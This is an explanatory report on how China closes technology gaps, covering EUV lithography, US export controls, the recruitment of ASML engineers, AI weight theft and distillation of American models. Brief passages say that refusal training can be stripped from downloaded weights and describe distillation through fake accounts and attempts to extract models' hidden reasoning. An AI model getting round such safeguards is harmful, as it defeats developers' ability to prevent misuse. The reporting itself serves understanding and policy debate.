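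China's leaders faced the same calculation in 2015. The country had plenty of launch practice, with 19 launches that year to SpaceX's seven. But the state had just paid for a new family of expendable rockets, including the Long March 5, 6 and 7, and had no large satellite constellation to launch on them. It gained a reason to change later, when it planned two internet constellations of more than ten thousand satellites each, which now take up many of its launches. The Long March family's 671st flight, on 10 October 2026, carried the 27th batch of such satellites, according to Global Times' *China's Long March rockets carry forward historic grit for new space exploration* (2026).

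Engines were the other constraint. The older Long March rockets use a few large engines on the first stage, which cannot throttle down far enough for a landing, and they burn poisonous propellants that make a returning booster dangerous to approach. A booster that lands needs a cluster of smaller engines, so it can touch down using only one or a few, and they must be able to restart in flight. China's first modern kerosene engine, the YF-100, flew only three months before the first Falcon 9 landing. The Long March 10B uses a descendant of it. LandSpace had to develop its methane engine from scratch and first landed a booster eleven years after its founding, compared with thirteen for SpaceX.

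Money mattered most for the private companies. Musk said in 2017 that SpaceX had spent at least $1 billion on reuse, and before that it had won NASA contracts worth well over $1 billion to carry cargo to the International Space Station. The Chinese government opened the launch business to private investors only in 2014, and start-ups there had to raise money for a rocket, an engine and a landing system at once, without a comparable contract. Other companies are at an earlier stage. Kuaizhou Aerospace aims to make the first orbital flight and recovery of its Kuaizhou-6 in 2027, according to Global Times' *China’s Kuaizhou-11 rocket launches commercial spacecraft complex for space experiments* (2026).

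SpaceX's secrets may matter more in the next few years than they did in the last ten. Its technicians have inspected boosters after more than 500 landings, and some boosters have flown more than thirty times. LandSpace took its nine engines apart one by one, replaced some of the fasteners and ran each engine again. Jiao Yamin, who heads planning at the company's engine plant, said the hardest decision was which parts to open and which to leave alone, and that only data from real flights can settle it.

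## AI chips: what China can copy and what it must build

SpaceX's rivals could watch its rockets land on video but had to build their own engines. Chinese chipmakers can study their target more closely, because China has hundreds of thousands of processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, and can take them apart. China still cannot make chips as good as Nvidia's. Most of what it lacks is manufacturing capability, and much of that depends on one kind of machine.

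### From a design file to a chip

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers send a file describing where billions of transistors (tiny switches) and the wires between them should go to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and its main Chinese counterpart is SMIC. Huawei, a Chinese electronics group, designs the Ascend processors that compete with Nvidia's.

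A foundry builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer it deposits a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern of light onto it and etches away the unwanted parts. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months.

Lithography machines project the pattern, and the wavelength of their light limits how fine it can be:

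smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for closely packed lines in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and immersion lithography, which keeps a film of water between lens and wafer to raise NA to 1.35. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

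A foundry without EUV can split one layer's pattern across several DUV exposures. Each exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Then 82 per cent of the chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 55 per cent work with three. Immersion DUV machines can reach the "7-nanometre" generation this way (generation names no longer describe any real dimension). Below that, EUV is "effectively indispensable", a South Korean industry representative says in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

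An AI processor also needs fast memory. In the simplest arrangement, a processor running a language model must read all the model's weights for each word it produces. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second, as it does in Nvidia's H200, the processor can give one user at most 48 words a second, however fast it calculates. High-bandwidth memory reaches such speeds because its makers stack memory chips, connect them with thousands of vertical wires and place the stack beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

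### What a finished chip reveals

A laboratory can grind a chip away layer by layer and photograph each one with an electron microscope. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, does this commercially. The photographs show the layout, dimensions and materials, but not the temperatures, gas mixtures, timings and cleaning steps that produced the layers. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with a British turbine blade, but a chip involves a thousand steps. The layout is also little use to another foundry, because Nvidia's engineers drew it to suit TSMC's process.

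China has little need for Nvidia's layout because Huawei can design its own processors, but Huawei has gone to considerable trouble to get another company to manufacture them. In October 2024 TechInsights opened one, an Ascend 910B, and found silicon made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made it for an intermediary. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million pieces in total.

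### Engineers who moved

People can bring manufacturing knowledge that can't be learned by examining a chip under a microscope, and they have been bringing it to China for more than twenty years. In 2003 TSMC sued SMIC, accusing it of hiring away staff and taking trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005. It lost a second case before a California jury in 2009, then paid TSMC another $200 million and gave it shares.

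SMIC's most important hire was probably Liang Mong-song, who became its joint chief executive in 2017. He had been a senior researcher at TSMC before going to Samsung, a move over which TSMC also sued. Under him SMIC started producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent, and 7-nanometre chips by 2021, about three years after TSMC's. In a December 2020 letter threatening to resign, Liang claimed that his team had done in three years what takes other companies ten or more. He was defending his record, but the dates support much of his claim.

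Chinese chipmakers' progress slowed at the point where TSMC began using EUV machines. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used only DUV machines, which SMIC also had. TSMC's 5-nanometre process, in production since 2020, uses EUV. The Korea Herald reports that Chinese firms claim results near 3 nanometres with repeated DUV exposures, but that most of their leading-edge production remains around 7.

Memory chips followed a similar course. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing technology to CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory. That December prosecutors charged ten more people and alleged that an engineer had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand. Even if CXMT had such notes, the company, which was founded in 2016, did not mass-produce 10-nanometre-class memory until 2023, seven years after Samsung.

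Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, had no such chance. In late 2018 the United States put it on a trade blacklist and charged it and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, with stealing secrets from Micron. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers from its nearly finished factory, and production stopped within months. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Even if Jinhua had Micron's secrets, it could not make chips without the machines and the people who service them.

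### The prototype in Shenzhen

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines that foundries can use. The machines cost about $250 million each. In each one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

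The best mirrors reflect about 70 per cent of the light, so after about eleven reflections only 2 per cent is left. If a rival's mirrors reflected 60 per cent, less than 0.4 per cent would reach the wafer, and each wafer would need more than five times as long under the light. A small shortfall in reflectivity can therefore make a machine commercially useless.

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account relies mainly on two anonymous sources, though Reuters supported parts of it with patents, auction listings and recruitment notices.

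Former ASML engineers built the machine, and the two sources thought that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019 China began recruiting chip experts abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and especially sought recently retired engineers born in China. ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from ASML machines, each with a camera filming the desk, and earn bonuses when they succeed.

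The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It could not build a prototype as small as ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus, so it made one many times larger to get more power. The mirrors remain the main weakness. China gives its recruits the central work, which the Soviet government did not do with its German rocket engineers. But Huawei, which coordinates much of the programme, keeps its own teams from knowing what the others are doing, which probably slows them.

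ASML has little legal protection against departing staff. It won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

In August, the headline of *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described "an EUV prototype with no chips". In October Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to a Russian report, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei also hopes that shorter connections and denser circuits will bring its chips by 2031 to a density that would otherwise need a 1.4-nanometre process, though this is the company's own forecast.

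The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source, which it said contained 90 per cent Chinese components and would be on sale within three to five years. Its reported performance falls far short of what a factory needs (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. He told The Korea Herald that China could demonstrate a machine but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within a decade. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never built one. A factory would also need suitable masks, protective films and light-sensitive chemicals.

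China has gone further with immersion DUV. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing these machines, and the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong were due to get the first ones in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the deployment as limited. The ChinaTechNews.com headline presents the news as refuting a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the forecast was about commercial-scale production. James puts Chinese output at five machines a year against ASML's 130, so the forecast may still turn out right.

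### Controls on chips and machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs most of the American export controls. The controls also apply to foreign companies such as TSMC because those companies use American software and equipment. The Dutch government, under American pressure since 2018, has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to a customer in China, and it has required licences for the more advanced immersion machines since 2023.

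| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| November 2023 | Licences also for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are |
| December 2024 | Controls on more equipment and on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

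The 2026 loosening followed months of lobbying by Nvidia. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a processor from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new limits require a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000, while Blackwell chips exceed the limit.

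To sell H200 chips to China, Nvidia also had to have them tested in the United States, pay the US government 25 per cent and keep sales to China below half of what it shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Beijing then limited imports because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China. It gave no reason, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had led the lobbying, had resigned the week before amid questions about Chinese access to its chips.

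Some chips enter China illegally, usually through companies elsewhere that buy servers, supposedly for their own use, and pass them on to Chinese buyers. Nobody has a reliable count of these chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) mentions a black market worth $1 billion. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, that would not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could generally rent such chips in other countries until that month.

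### Renting chips abroad

BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power did not count as an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Data centres in South-east Asia grew by selling this service. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. If so, China would need to increase its remaining capacity by a third to make up for losing it.

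The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. That is equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100s, the H200's predecessor, at about 16,000 TPP each. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model used 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. On 750 such chips, the run would have lasted about five months. The threshold therefore allows modest use but makes training a large model very slow.

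Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad also need a licence if their owner starts using them this way. Retailers and social media companies keep an exemption for systems that only recommend products or posts.

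The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points, unless the buyer is American. Foundries now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips made for designers that BIS has not approved, which should make it harder to use an intermediary as Huawei did.

In its 1 December guidance, BIS gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission and said it would judge each request separately, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

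The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote computing. Congress has not passed the bill. If a court decided that BIS needed the bill, it could strike down parts of the rule.

### How much computing China has lost

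Neither Huawei nor Nvidia publishes the number of AI processors it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. He had reason to make the controls look effective, and independent estimates were higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of chips made by TSMC. But the Nvidia H200s held in Hong Kong alone numbered three times his estimate.

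Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). If each processor, with its share of the servers and cables, brought in $40,000, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million. Even if Huawei's output had grown fivefold since Kessler's estimate, to a million processors a year, Nvidia would sell as many in about five weeks, and its chips are faster.

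Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, has released a major version about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The same person said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, and that K4 might slip to mid-2027.

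One anonymous person described this forecast, which assumes a complete cut-off that had not happened by early December. Moonshot is also unusually exposed to a cut-off because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Lin that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the data-centre rule applies there too.

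Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is late in releasing its GLM-5.5 model. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but the delay began before the rule and has other causes, including American companies' measures against distillation.

### Delay or replacement

Supporters of the controls say they delay China by years, because the machines and the skill to use them are scarce. Reuters' sources inside the Chinese programme also say the restrictions have slowed it for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. These sources are more credible on this point than American officials, since people building a domestic replacement have no obvious reason to praise the controls.

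Nvidia has argued for years that export controls weaken America's lead. When the Biden administration announced wider controls in January 2025, the company complained in a blog post of "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a ban gives Huawei a protected market, where it earns money and Chinese programmers learn to use its chips. Nvidia had a large financial interest in this argument, but bans do help domestic suppliers in this way. SMIC and CXMT had little reason to put up with an inferior Chinese lithography machine while they could freely buy ASML's.

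A related worry is that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. The Semiconductor Industry Association made this case to BIS (SIA (2024)), noting that China accounted for 35 per cent of American chip sales in 2022. The argument fits Nvidia poorly, since its profit doubled in the latest quarter although the licensed chips it sold to China brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Companies that make ordinary chips or factory equipment may have suffered more, because they don't have Nvidia's queue of other customers.

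Selling chips to China has not obviously discouraged it from developing its own either. In 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the US was selling Nvidia's weaker H20 to China to get developers there "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World reports that Beijing responded by telling companies not to buy the H20, and later banned purchases of Nvidia chips. In 2026 Beijing held up Nvidia's H200s. Since the Chinese government turns away foreign chips when it can get them, it will probably support Huawei whatever Washington does.

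Phenomenal World also argues that DeepSeek's successful model of January 2025 shows the controls fail, because Chinese developers either don't need American chips or can get them anyway. A third possibility is that the controls had not yet had time to take full effect, because developers still had chips bought before the sales were banned. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

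Reports of Chinese models trained on Chinese chips would be the strongest evidence that China can replace foreign chips. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites a June 2026 model that might match a leading American one at cybersecurity and was "reportedly trained on indigenously produced chips", but names neither the model nor the source. In May 2025 Huawei researchers described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend processors, so it is possible to train a large model on Chinese chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have since worked with Huawei to make training on its chips reliable.

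Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that "the real benchmark going forward" would be the performance of models trained entirely on domestic chips. He evidently thought no one had met it by December 2026. Triolo expects 2027 to show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Even if a run succeeded, it would be necessary to check the hardware's origin, because the Ascend 910B contained TSMC silicon. BIS said in 2025 that American technology had probably gone into the design or production of Huawei's more advanced Ascend chips too, according to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025).

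### The lead in lithography

The two kinds of lithography machine give a rough test of the argument, because China could buy one of them and not the other.

| | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines in commercial use | About 2006 | 2019 |
| Could China buy them? | Yes, with limits from 2023 | No |
| First Chinese equivalent | 2026, a few machines | 2030 at the earliest |
| Lead | 20 years | 11 years or more |

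China took twenty years to field an immersion machine, and for most of that time it could import them. It produced its own within three years of the Dutch export limits. Chinese engineers had been working on such machines long before, so the limits cannot explain all of the progress. But the limits did give Chinese factories a reason to accept a domestic machine. The EUV lead looks shorter, but 2030 is only a target for making working chips with a prototype. If Ahn is right that a usable machine will take more than a decade, the lead will exceed seventeen years.

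T_leak for EUV was about one year, since recruiters were approaching ASML's staff by 2020. T_build is ten years if the insiders' date is right. Nobody knows T_own, but Reuters reports that analysts had expected China to need about another decade, until about 2035, which would make T_own sixteen years. If these estimates are right, the engineers who moved saved China five years, and perfect secrecy at ASML would have extended the West's lead by that much. Under Ahn's forecast, the time they saved, if any, can't yet be measured.

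For a company that only wants to use EUV, the delay comes almost entirely from being unable to buy the machines. SMIC ordered one from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed its export. If it had arrived in 2019 and taken two years to bring into production, SMIC could have been making chips with it in 2021, nine years before the earliest date for a Chinese machine. Blocking the sale has therefore probably delayed China's use of EUV while giving it a stronger reason to build its own machines, so both supporters and opponents of the controls can cite lithography as evidence.

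## How AI models reach rivals: staff, papers, stolen weights and distillation

An AI model is a computer file that a rival can copy, whereas a country that cannot buy a lithography machine has to build one. A language model consists of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Developers set them in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model on particular tasks, such as writing software.

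Rivals can obtain an AI company's training methods, its model weights or its models' answers. If they learn the methods, they must still pay for the computing to train a model. If they copy the weights, they have the finished model. They can also collect the answers and use them to train their own model, which is called distillation.

### Methods that leave with people and papers

For years AI researchers published their best methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model, in 2017. The leading American companies became much more secretive after about 2022, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Engineers can still lawfully move to a rival as long as they take no documents, and they bring what they remember with them. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui,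 a senior Google researcher, moved to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lead its AI research.

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential Google files to a personal account, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered Google's own AI processors, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

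In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts. By comparison, Su Bin, who had helped hackers steal aircraft data, got 46 months. Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions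 on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The case is weak evidence that theft helped China catch up. Ding's files described the computers that train models, not a model or a method for training one. Zhisuan would have needed a foundry to make Google's processors, and the best foundries could not freely supply it. The software was easier to reuse, but there is no public evidence that Zhisuan built anything comparable to Google's system before prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024.

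### A finished product in a file

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, which is common, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The hackers who took the F-35 data also copied terabytes, but Shenyang still had to build a factory line, find an engine and test an aircraft. Someone who copies a model's weights skips all the equivalent work.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them where anyone could download them. A week later a programmer had the smaller versions running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford soon improved one of them for less than $600, using answers they had bought from an OpenAI model. In an internal memo that leaked that May, a Google engineer relied heavily on this episode to argue that the big companies had "no moat". Woodward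 and Rogoyski (2026) still cite that claim as a description of the industry in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

Many developers now publish their weights deliberately, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, downloaded the file, installed it on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of the scores that Z.AI had claimed. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) the following month. T_build was therefore a few weeks at most for an organisation that had no part in developing the model, compared with eighteen years for Shenyang.

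A rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Nvidia's H200 can hold 141 gigabytes of weights in its memory, so one running copy of Kimi K3 would take about twenty of them. An intelligence agency could easily get that many, but serving millions of customers or running thousands of automated programmers takes far more. Export controls on chips would therefore limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, though they could not stop the theft.

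Running a model well also takes some skill, though not much. When CAISI left out an instruction that Z.AI recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. *How far behind are open models* suggests that careless hosting by outside companies may make Chinese models look worse than they are. A developer can put this knowledge in a page of instructions, unlike the skill of hanging a sapphire, which the Glasgow physicists could not learn that way.

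Someone who has a model's weights can refine it further, as the Stanford researchers did, but training a better model from scratch takes the methods, the data and the chips. In 2024 this was a strong reason not to worry much about theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not help China much. He made an exception for a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to develop its successor.

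Companies that sell access to a model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after an American government order. They can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

No company has announced that a foreign state stole the weights of one of the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a successful thief would keep quiet. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, argues that the most attractive targets are models that companies are still testing or use only internally. A thief could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would need fewer restricted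 chips.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer questions and then trains a weaker "student" model to give the same answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* acknowledges.

The details explain why weights are worth more to a distiller than answers. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent, "Sydney" 8 per cent and all other words 2 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

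loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each word w and q(w) is the student's. A student that gives the three possibilities 50, 40 and 10 per cent has a loss of 0.74. One that matches the teacher exactly has a loss of 0.38, the lowest possible. Over millions of passages the student picks up the teacher's doubts as well as its answers, including the fact that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Perth.

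Only someone who holds the weights can see all of these probabilities. A customer usually receives just the word "Canberra", so the student trains as if the teacher had given that answer a probability of 100%. The customer gets less information from each answer and has to ask more questions. The company can also notice the questioning and cut off the customer's access, but it cannot cut off someone who has stolen the weights.

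Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to see how Chinese developers use distillation, and Khaleej Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the technique is attractive because developers get repeated use out of one expensive query.

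Distillation needs a student model that has already been pre-trained, and it does not supply the chips for that pre-training. The student also learns only what the distiller thinks to ask about, and the answers don't show how the teacher learned to give them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In the model of a lead, distillation is a partial leak that starts again with each new release. The leak can start soon after a release. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, as iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says* reported.

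### Nearly 200 million exchanges

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was distilling its models and those of other American companies. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models.

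On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Two days later Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 151 million of these exchanges, between May and July, to Alibaba, and more than 12 million, in two weeks of July, to DeepSeek. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working they do before answering, and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

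If the Shanghai team's 10,750 examples made a useful difference to a large model, 151 million exchanges could plausibly make a big one. But some of the 200 million exchanges may not have been training material. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. That would be unauthorised resale, though a company could also keep the replies for training. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them and used its February accusation to argue for tighter controls on chips.

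Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That same month in Chengdu, American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators, who called distillation a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. The Chinese government encourages distillation in official documents as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but Reuters found no document in which it told companies to distil American models.

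The Chinese officials have a reasonable legal point, because distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on their terms of service, which restrict customers from using answers to build competing models. American companies have also taken other people's work. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. However, using fake accounts to get round a ban is harder to defend than distillation itself. In July Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, threatened sanctions against firms that covertly distilled models on an industrial scale.

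People who know the industry disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

An anonymous source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights. In November 2026, when GLM-5.5 was due, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size, according to The Business Times. Another person said that safeguards have also slowed Moonshot, which has started distilling models from Google and Meta. Distillation probably matters a good deal, since a company would be unlikely to wait for answers from rivals' models if it didn't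 need them. But the delay is short so far, it has other causes, and the evidence is anonymous.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocking distillation to have its strongest effect in the near term, because it mostly affects post-training, which developers use to refine existing models between major releases. He told Lin that the limits on overseas computing will do more damage to the next generation of models, which needs large pre-training runs.

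### Measuring the lead in months

Outsiders have to estimate a fighter's lead from photographs and parades, but anyone can test an AI model on the day it comes out. Most evaluators measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between the two releases. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is also a fair guide to how far China is behind.

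Using an index that combines many tests into one score, the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. Its newest figure, for October 2026, puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the first public analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, was published in July 2026. It put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

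| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Subject | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average | General | Varies | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General | Varies | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
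| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | Not named | 6 to 7 months |

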